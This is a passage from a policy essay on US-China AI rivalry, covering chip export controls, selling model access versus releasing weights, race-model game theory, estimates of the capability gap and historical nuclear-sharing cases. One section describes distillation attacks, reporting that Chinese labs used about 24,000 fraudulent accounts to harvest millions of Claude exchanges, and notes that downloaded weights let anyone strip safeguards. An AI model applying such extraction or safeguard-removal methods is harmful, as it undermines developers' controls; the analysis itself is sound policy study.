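Supporters of sales answer that withholding chips makes China build better ones. In May 2025, Huang called the export controls a failure for this reason. Chinese experts interviewed for a state media report, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), also predicted that tighter curbs could prompt more home-grown innovation. In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, and James found Chinese chips taking over that market by August 2026.

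This shows that controls gave Huawei customers, but not that sales would have kept China dependent. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, when Chinese companies could still buy any Nvidia chip they wanted. More tellingly, it held back imports of the H20 and then the H200 after Washington had agreed to sell them, although its own laboratories were short of chips. A government willing to accept that shortage for the sake of independence is unlikely to abandon its chip industry because a better foreign product is available.

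The strategy may work better on Chinese companies than on Beijing. ByteDance and Tencent took H200s when Beijing let them, and developers who already use CUDA have good reason to prefer Nvidia. But Beijing can block these purchases by refusing import licences, and it has more reason to do so each time Washington reverses its policy.

Even if selling chips makes a rival dependent, the dependence is temporary. Huawei's 910C already has about three-quarters of the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's H200, so the H200's remaining advantages are mostly its memory, its software and the number Nvidia can make. Once Huawei can make enough chips of adequate quality, threatening to stop H200 sales will no longer work. The leader could keep its leverage by offering newer chips, but each new offer would give the rival more computing power.

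### Access that the leader can withdraw

Selling access to a model avoids some of these problems. The customer sends questions through an online interface and gets back answers but not the model's weights. The developer can limit how much each customer uses, refuse dangerous requests and close an account at any time. OpenAI blocked access to its interface from China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025.

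A developer that releases a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's help, remove its safeguards and train it further. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a version of Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no way to switch off the copies.

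The US government controls chips rather than model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for the weights of some advanced models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category. For now, whether a rival obtains the weights depends mainly on American companies' choices and how well they protect their computers against theft.

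### How answers leak know-how

A rival can still learn a great deal from access through an interface. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. That model learns ways of solving problems that the stronger model's developer found at great expense, even though the rival never sees the weights or the training methods.

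In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek measured how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's output. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model in two ways and tested each version on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The version trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, solved 47.0% of them. The version trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. The smaller model thus came close to R1 without repeating the expensive trial and error.

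DeepSeek owned both models and could use R1's full reasoning. American companies usually hide most of their models' reasoning from customers, so a rival learns less from each answer and needs more of them, though it may be able to get them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic supports strict export controls and has a commercial interest in the matter, and its count does not show how much these exchanges improved the three companies' models.

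Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the leader's model, weakens the claim that a leader can sell a product and keep the know-how. Closing the rival's account stops new answers, but the rival keeps those it has collected, much as Soviet engineers kept the Nene engines after Britain banned further sales. The leader is still better protected than Britain was, because a model trained on old answers falls behind as the leader improves, and the rival still needs chips to train and run it. Controls on chips and on access therefore reinforce each other.

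China has begun to make a similar distinction for its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Beijing would thus let foreigners use its most sensitive models while keeping the models themselves at home. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. If China enforces such rules strictly, American developers will also find it harder to learn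 from their Chinese rivals.

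## How large the lead is and how long it will last

A leader that is sure its lead is large and lasting has little reason to share anything beyond safety technology, because it will finish first whether or not the laggard holds back. If it expects the laggard to catch up within a few years, it has more to gain from a deal but less time to make one. People who favor withholding capabilities and people who favor a deal may therefore disagree mainly about how large the lead is and how long it will last.

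Stafford and Trager compared a deal with a race and found that a deal may require a middle-sized gap. Other models describe the race in more detail, and how the gap changes the risks that states take without a deal.

### A hostile laggard within reach

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models two states learning to use a dangerous technology in three steps. A state at the third level of knowledge can use it without risk. At lower levels, a state can either wait or try to win at once and risk a disaster that harms both states. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses, where e is between 0 and 1 and represents the enmity between the states.

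A laggard at the first level that is certain to lose if it waits may gamble on its immature technology. Suppose, with invented odds, that the gamble has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of achieving nothing, after which the leader wins. If the laggard values its own win at 0, a disaster at −1 and the leader's win at −e, gambling is worth −0.11 − 0.7e and waiting is worth −e, so it gambles if e is above about 0.37. A less hostile laggard, with a lower e, waits, and so does one whose technology is too poor to have a real chance of winning.

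If this laggard reached the second level, it could use an equally powerful version that it understood better, with a disaster risk of perhaps 1% instead of 11%. Between bitter enemies, a tie can therefore be less dangerous than a small gap. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but they think reducing the enmity may work better.

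### Knowing where the rival stands

Both states in that model can see each other's position, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager ask what changes when they can't. In their model, each state decides how much of its research capability to devote to safety. The rest determines its chance of winning, and the amount the winner devoted to safety determines its chance of avoiding a disaster.

In the simplest race, the better performer always wins, so a leader that can see its rival gives up only as much safety as it must to stay ahead. Suppose losing is 90% as bad as a disaster, and one unit of capability is enough for complete safety. The chance of disaster is then 67% with a lead of 0.3 units, 33% with a lead of 0.6, and zero with a lead of 0.9 or more.

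Learning the rival's position therefore lowers the risk if the two states turn out to be far apart and raises it if they are close. Whether openness is safer overall depends on how reliably a small performance lead brings victory. In the paper's main numerical example, secrecy becomes safer than openness once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would give up, but they could not see how many missiles he had, feared they were behind and built faster. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, publicly demonstrated that the Soviets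 really were slightly ahead, and it started a race too. The model can account for both reactions, but a simpler explanation is that the United States could afford to compete and had no intention of conceding.

### When each side would pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would pause its pursuit of artificial superintelligence out of self-interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. In their model, each state chooses once whether to race or to pause and put safety first. A state that pauses can still win, so even if every state pauses, someone still builds superintelligence, but safely.

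The outcome depends on four quantities. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap, σ is the technological uncertainty, and e is now the base of natural logarithms. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. If control of the technology is lost, both states lose C.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses has none. They then find four possible outcomes:

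- In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both race.
- In *Trust*, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In *Safe Harmony*, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

The table uses their formulas to show which values of C produce each outcome in a contest where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

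| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Equally matched rivals can agree to pause at a lower C than any other pair in the table, but unless C is very high, each must trust the other to pause. With a larger lead, trust matters less because the leader will pause alone, but the laggard may then exploit its caution. In this model, the laggard never gives up out of discouragement, because it loses nothing by racing unless it wins. Even a laggard that is hopelessly far behind keeps racing until C reaches about 4.2.

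Doubling the uncertainty makes a pause much easier. For equal rivals, it lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because a burst of speed is less likely to decide the contest. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the original thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure by judgement, placing it between forecasts of human extinction, whose median is often about 5%, and an older survey in which experts gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The choice matters because the same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. At 5%, the thresholds for equal rivals become 2.9 and 5.2, and at 30% they become 0.6 and 21. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

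Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence comes from open letters, American opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of how Beijing would weigh that fear against coming second. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that a higher level of risk can instead prolong a race if the danger persists after development stops, because firms already living with that danger have less left to protect.

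### Why the models disagree about close races

In all three models, states take more risks when they are hostile to each other or when the winner's prize is large, and a leader far enough ahead can be careful. The models differ on whether equality is dangerous. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, rivals are most reckless when they are equal and can see each other's capabilities, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, equal rivals may be safer than unequal ones.

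This is because the two papers make different assumptions about what a state gains by catching up and whether it can wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that catches up learns to use the technology more safely as well as more powerfully, and it can wait until it knows more. For Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, a state can increase safety only by giving up performance, and no state can wait. A leader may therefore reduce the danger by teaching a hostile laggard to handle a technology safely, but help that only makes the laggard more capable may turn a comfortable lead into a close race.

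*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries, so it leaves out the size of the lead. Both countries accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the shared risk. If it doesn't, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. In Safe Harmony, each country would do best to hold back whatever the other did. This never occurs in the model, because one reckless country exposes both to the full risk and the other gains no safety by holding back alone.

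There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half but carried a growing risk of a setback. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they were behind. The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the models hurts both sides.

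### How long the atomic monopoly lasted

The gap is a given in the models, but a government has to estimate it and guess how long it will last. American forecasts of how long the atomic monopoly would last differed widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, told the Secretary of War that any nation with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. He counted on Western control of high-grade uranium ore and thought poorly of Soviet industry.

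The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. On 20 September, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite an estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, so Groves would have been wrong by more than a decade even without it.

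The United States had earlier made the opposite mistake of overestimating a rival. It built the bomb partly because it feared a German one, but the German programme was far behind, and Einstein later said he would not have helped to start the American project if he had known. Underestimating the Soviet Union then gave the United States a false sense of how much time it had. Its monopoly had three years left when it proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, but a government that believed Groves's estimate would have seen no need to improve the terms.

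### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

Four years may be a poor guide to how long leads last in later technologies. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become too complex for latecomers to copy quickly. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about a thousand lines of software, while the F-35 needs more than five million. Each added part can interfere with others in ways that engineers discover only by building and testing. What they learn becomes tacit knowledge spread across thousands of specialists, so a spy who steals the drawings gets only a small part of it.

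Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany put its answer to the British battleship *Dreadnought* into service within three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and the first ones flew with Russian engines. Although China had spied extensively on American aircraft programmes, Gilli and Gilli judge that the J-20 still fell short of the F-22. The greater complexity of stealth fighters is a plausible reason that China took longer, but China also had to build much of its aerospace industry along the way, while Imperial Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers.

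Like a stealth fighter, AI is hard to develop, but a finished model is a file. Stafford and colleagues note that thieves may lack the means to build a physical weapon from a stolen design, whereas a cyberweapon's stolen code is the weapon itself. A stolen AI model would likewise work immediately on suitable chips. The thief would still lack the skills to build the next model, so the gap would close suddenly and then begin to reopen.

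### The distance between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

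Estimates of the gap in scores have varied far more. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record.

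Two months later, the best American model scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one scored 47. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, contrasts this 18-point gap with one of 4 points in January. But Artificial Analysis had changed its test on 27 October, giving more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must complete on its own. On the new test, the gap was 12 points at first and grew to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese one by 1. The wider gap may reflect little more than the timing of model releases.

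The measured lead can depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, where Chinese developers lead, with the best closed ones. It finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Developers also choose which results to publish. On 35 tests that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot reported for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

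Score gaps are also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months. Yet in the first months of 2026, when the best open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, Epoch AI measured their lag at four months. The shorter lag would make sense if the best score had recently been rising faster than 14 points a year.

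These figures exclude models that laboratories have not released. The leading American companies have stronger systems than the ones they sell, so the real gap may be wider, though Chinese companies may hold models back too. Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can afford to run. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A country with more chips and cheaper models could use far more AI even if each side's best models were equally good.

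### What shortens a lead

Leaders reveal a good deal without meaning to help a rival. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, which described in general terms how it had made the atomic bomb. Demonstrating a result can be enough to help a rival, even when the leader keeps its methods secret. OpenAI has kept the size and training methods of its leading models secret since GPT-4 in 2023. In September 2024 it released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model and described how it had trained it.

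Hiring can transfer tacit knowledge as well. In early 2025 ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, in charge of basic research in its main AI team. One experienced researcher can tell a laboratory which approaches have already failed. Papers rarely include this information, and it is hard to learn from stolen files.

American controls on chips, and companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, may slow Chinese laboratories. So far, publication, imitation and hiring have helped keep their lag between four and fourteen months despite a large difference in resources.

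### What could lengthen it

The difference in computing power is growing. Huxiu cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has. DeepSeek has not progressed 36 times more slowly, so computing power alone evidently does not determine how fast a laboratory progresses. It would matter more if laboratories could use it to run AI systems that do the research.

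American laboratories have begun to use AI to develop AI. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's model-development tasks that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents did half a working day of work per researcher each day in May and 5.7 working days in October. Yet the number of experiments per active experimenter was only 68% above its 2025 level. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but an elevenfold increase in agent labour clearly did not produce an elevenfold increase in experiments or progress.

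Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually good score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

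The October account deserves more weight because it came with measurements, and an executive has reasons to make a company's progress sound self-sustaining. Both accounts may be true if the effect was too small to see in the index before October and grew afterwards. Either way, the case for a runaway American lead depends on a trend that is only a few months old.

If the speed-up is real, the calendar lag, which Epoch AI reports, will reflect it only slowly. Suppose the laggard is seven months behind and only the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the laggard has made 12. The catch-up time would have risen from 7 months to 19, but the calendar lag would have risen only to 9.5.

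A leader that expected such a speed-up would have less reason to share, because its rival would be less and less likely to overtake it. But a laggard that reached the same conclusion would be in nearly the same position as the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that is certain to lose if it waits. If it were hostile enough and its existing systems gave it a chance of winning, it would have reason to use them before it understood their risks.

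## Whether the leader will keep its promise as its lead grows

A laggard that stops its research today depends on what the leader chooses to do years later, when the gap may be much wider. Giving the laggard everything at once would not hold it to its promise, so the two sides have to trade a little at a time, and the deal lasts only while each still wants something from the other. How long the deal lasts depends heavily on what the leader gives in return.

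### How a cash deal unravels

Stafford and Trager extended their race model to let the leader pay cash instead of sharing discoveries. They found that the most the leader is willing to pay falls steadily, although cash seems the safest payment because the laggard learns nothing from it. Only the leader does research under such a deal, so the gap grows and the leader has less and less to fear from a race. If the laggard would eventually give up without being paid, the leader will stop paying once the gap reaches that point.

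An example with invented numbers shows why this can ruin the deal from the start. Suppose a laggard three discoveries behind would give up unpaid. When it is two behind, the chance to race is worth 10 to it, and the leader will pay at most 3 per period to prevent that. The leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and its next one will end the payments. With a discount factor of 0.95, the laggard values them at

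3 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) = 7.0

which is less than 10, so it races.

Now suppose the laggard is only one discovery behind, where racing is worth 20 to it, and the leader again offers 3 per period. Both know that the laggard will start racing after the leader's next discovery. The payments until then are worth 7.0 to the laggard, and the later race is worth 8.8 after discounting for the wait. The total of 15.8 is less than 20, so the laggard races at once. The leader also has little reason to pay for restraint that it expects to end so soon.

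If the leader had only a 5% chance of a discovery in each period, the laggard two behind would value the same payments at about 31 and accept them. The payments would still end eventually, but too far in the future to matter much.

### When money works and when technology does

Stafford and Trager find that cash deals can be self-enforcing under some conditions, and that a technology-sharing deal would also work in some of these cases. Sharing technology works where cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Quick discoveries make cash payments end sooner, but they don't do this to a sharing deal, because sharing keeps the gap constant. And if transformative AI is distant, the laggard can expect many years of shared discoveries.

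In some cases only money works, and the main example suggests how this can happen. There, even a laggard with no chance of winning gains about 2.2 per period from its own research, which lowers the leader's payoff by about 3.7. A regular payment of 3 would therefore leave both better off, and the leader would have no reason to stop paying, since the laggard would never give up its research unpaid. At the same gap, the leader would break a sharing deal.

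The crucial difference between sharing capabilities and paying money is that sharing preserves the laggard's threat to resume research. If the leader pays instead, the threat lasts only if the laggard would want to do research no matter how far behind it fell.

Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also compensate a laggard by letting it use a technology without learning how it works, for instance through an online interface to an AI model. By the same logic, this should have much the same effect as paying the laggard money. The laggard benefits from the technology while the gap in know-how grows, and if the leader cuts off access, the laggard has to restart its own research from further behind.

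### If both sides can see the last discovery coming

A sharing deal protects the trailing state only until the leader makes the decisive discovery. The leader keeps that discovery for itself, and the trailing state's threat to resume the race no longer deters the leader.

In the model, the deal lasts partly because neither state knows which discovery will be transformative. If both knew that the next discovery would be the last, the laggard would expect nothing more from the deal and would resume research for whatever it could still gain. Expecting this, the leader would withhold its previous transfer, because the laggard would not hold back in return. The same reasoning applies to each earlier transfer, so the deal would unravel backwards from the final discovery, as the cash deal unravels from the final payment.

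Resuming the race that late would also be a poor substitute for the lost deal. In the main example, a laggard two discoveries behind normally has a 24% chance of winning, but only about 7% if the leader needs just one more discovery.

A sharing deal is therefore most dependable while the breakthrough seems far off and its timing is hard to predict. Clear signs that it is near, such as AI systems visibly speeding up the development of their successors, could break the deal before the breakthrough arrives.

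### Britain's lost partnership, 1943–58

Britain once gave up most of its own atomic work and relied on a promise by the United States, which was more advanced, to share, roughly as the laggard does in Stafford and Trager's bargain. The two countries were allies, so the case is little guide to how a leader would treat an enemy, but if such a promise is hard to keep between allies, rivals have more reason to worry.

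British scientists were among the first to explore the military use of atomic energy, in 1940 and 1941, but by 1943 the American project was much larger. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the weapon against each other and pooled their efforts, reasoning that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful. Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, later summarised the terms in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The two countries would exchange research freely, but would share information about building and running large plants only through special arrangements. Roosevelt and his successors would decide what commercial benefit Britain received after the war.

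A year later the two leaders made a broader promise at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. The text appears with a letter from Churchill in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The agreement called for full collaboration for military and commercial purposes to continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. But when Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs.

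In November 1945 the new president, Harry Truman, and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it meant. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, wanted information for building large plants in Britain. He urged his Canadian counterpart to take a strong position on the wording, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946).

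Truman's memoirs, in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, reproduce much of his argument with Attlee. Truman replied in April 1946 that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build another plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had. He also thought such help would undermine the three countries' public call for international control of atomic energy. Attlee answered in June that Britain had concentrated on radar and jet propulsion during the war because it trusted it would receive the atomic knowledge gained in America.

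Attlee got no immediate answer, because Truman was waiting for Congress. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August, barred the exchange of even industrial information until there were effective and enforceable safeguards against its destructive use. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements. When Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin complained in June 1947 that the United States had not honoured them, an American diplomat replied that the law prevented a full exchange, according to a State Department telegram (1947).

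The American position had some basis in the Quebec Agreement, which did not guarantee Britain any plant designs. But the wording had not prevented cooperation while both countries wanted the bomb quickly. Once the United States had it, American officials needed British help less and had more reason to read their obligations narrowly.

The later dealings over uranium fit the theory even better. The United States still needed ore, and Attlee complained that it cooperated on raw materials, where it benefited, but much less on information. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally. Arneson describes how this left Britain with far more ore than it could use while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 Washington decided to reopen negotiations, with the British stockpile as one of its main objectives.

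The resulting agreement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and allowed cooperation in areas that the parties would choose together, and they settled on nine. The United States then received most of the available ore but remained less willing to share information than Britain wanted. British stocks fell to what current operations required. Britain had traded away its best bargaining asset for a limited exchange that American law could restrict.

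Britain received much more help after it had resumed the race. It decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, tested one in October 1952 and tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. Its wartime partnership helped make this possible. William Penney, who led the British weapon project, had worked at Los Alamos. In this respect the case fits what Stafford and Trager expect, because shared knowledge helped Britain go on alone when the sharing stopped.

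*Public Law 235* (U.S. Congress, 1951) allowed the government to pass certain restricted data to other countries. On 2 July 1958, Congress went much further and let the president exchange information about weapons with an ally, provided that the ally had already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and needed the information to improve its own weapons (U.S. Congress, 1958). The United States and the United Kingdom signed a cooperation agreement the next day. The 1958 law's condition remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

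The condition rewarded Britain for having refused to depend on American promises. That is a discouraging precedent for a trailing state asked to give up its programme. But Washington's reasons for the change differed from those in the race model, since it did not fear losing a war to Britain. It wanted stronger allies after the launch of Sputnik, and it gave away less by sharing with a country that already had the bomb.

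### The bomb that Moscow did not send

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. The Chinese government revealed the agreement in August 1963, in a statement attacking Soviet policy, and said that Moscow had torn it up on 20 June 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, largely confirmed this in his memoirs, recalling that Soviet specialists had packed the bomb for shipment before he and his colleagues decided not to send it.

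Khrushchev needed Mao Zedong's political support at a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, because some of his own colleagues had tried to remove him that June. Mao gave it, and could hardly withdraw it afterwards. The Soviet Union still had to supply the sample bomb in return for this support. China had not promised to limit its own weapons.

By 1959 Khrushchev was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and the Soviet letter refusing to give China the bomb cited those talks. Relations with China had also worsened in 1958, when Mao rejected Soviet proposals for a shared radio station and submarine fleet and then shelled islands held by the government on Taiwan. Khrushchev's memoirs emphasize Chinese insults more than the test ban. Both governments gave their accounts after they had fallen out, so neither is neutral, but they agree that the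 Soviet Union made the promise and withdrew it.

Soviet help had been narrowing the gap with China, so a widening gap does not explain this breach. Moscow needed Mao's goodwill less, and a China with its own bomb would have been harder to control. The case therefore shows that a constant gap is less reassuring than the model suggests. A leader can also stop needing cooperation because its politics change or because it finds a more valuable partner.

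The Soviet withdrawal delayed China's bomb but did not prevent it. Soviet weapon designers had lectured in Beijing in 1958, and Soviet engineers had helped to equip a plant at Lanzhou that later enriched the uranium for China's first bomb. Moscow recalled its advisers in the summer of 1960. Chinese scientists continued without them under the codename 596, which stood for June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal. They tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. If China had stopped its own work in 1957 in exchange for Soviet promises, it would have been much further from a bomb in 1959.

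### Reagan offers to share a shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. A working shield would have threatened the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American attack. Reagan said he wanted to make nuclear missiles obsolete for both sides, and repeatedly offered to share the technology.

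Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defence technology. According to the American record of their Geneva meeting in November 1985, he objected that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. Britain's experience after the United States restricted nuclear sharing in 1946 gave his objection some support. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy machinery. The Reagan administration was then trying to tighten allied controls on exports to the Soviet bloc.

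Reagan's written terms also allowed the leader to deploy defences without sharing them. In a letter of July 1986 he proposed that both sides do only research, development and testing until the end of 1991. After that, a side that wanted to deploy defences would have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either side could deploy after six months' notice. The Soviet Union might therefore have accepted years of American research and then faced an American shield without one of its own.

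Gorbachev asked the United States to confine its work on the programme to laboratories for ten years, which could have benefited him immediately. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

Reagan probably meant his offer to share a missile shield, since he made it often, in private as well as in public. But he would leave office in January 1989, long before a shield could be ready, so his successors would decide whether to share it. George H. W. Bush and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin agreed in 1992 to explore a joint defence against missiles, but the Clinton administration did not pursue the idea. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, so the case is evidence about whether a rival will believe such a promise, but not about whether a leader would keep it.

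### A promise not to use a decisive advantage

Besides a supply of old discoveries, a laggard that fears for its survival wants assurance that the leader will not use its eventual advantage to destroy or subjugate it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make this promise believable if AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They call an attack on another country's survival "trampling", and a credible policy of not doing it "restraint".

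The technical fears resemble those of the 1980s. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes worries that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile shield. It doubts that such fears would lead to preventive war, partly because policymakers who lack concrete evidence may dismiss the danger as science fiction. But it also says governments might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, especially if a rival's AI systems were plainly improving at an explosive rate. A leader may therefore have to make its promise believable before its rival sees how much it needs that promise.

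Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, the leader's power will grow. A fine or a damaged reputation that would deter the United States today might not deter a country with overwhelming military force and a much larger economy. Second, the leader's intentions may change. Voters may choose another president, and the same officials may become more ambitious when domination is within reach. Hyde Park and Reagan's shield illustrate the second problem on a smaller scale, since each promise depended on a president who would no longer be in office when it had to be kept.

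### What a leader could stake on its word

A costly signal makes a promise more believable by tying it to a loss for the leader. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the leader bears the loss and whether its later conduct affects the size of that loss.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness as a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | The penalty may be small beside the gains from domination |
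| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a visible measure | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
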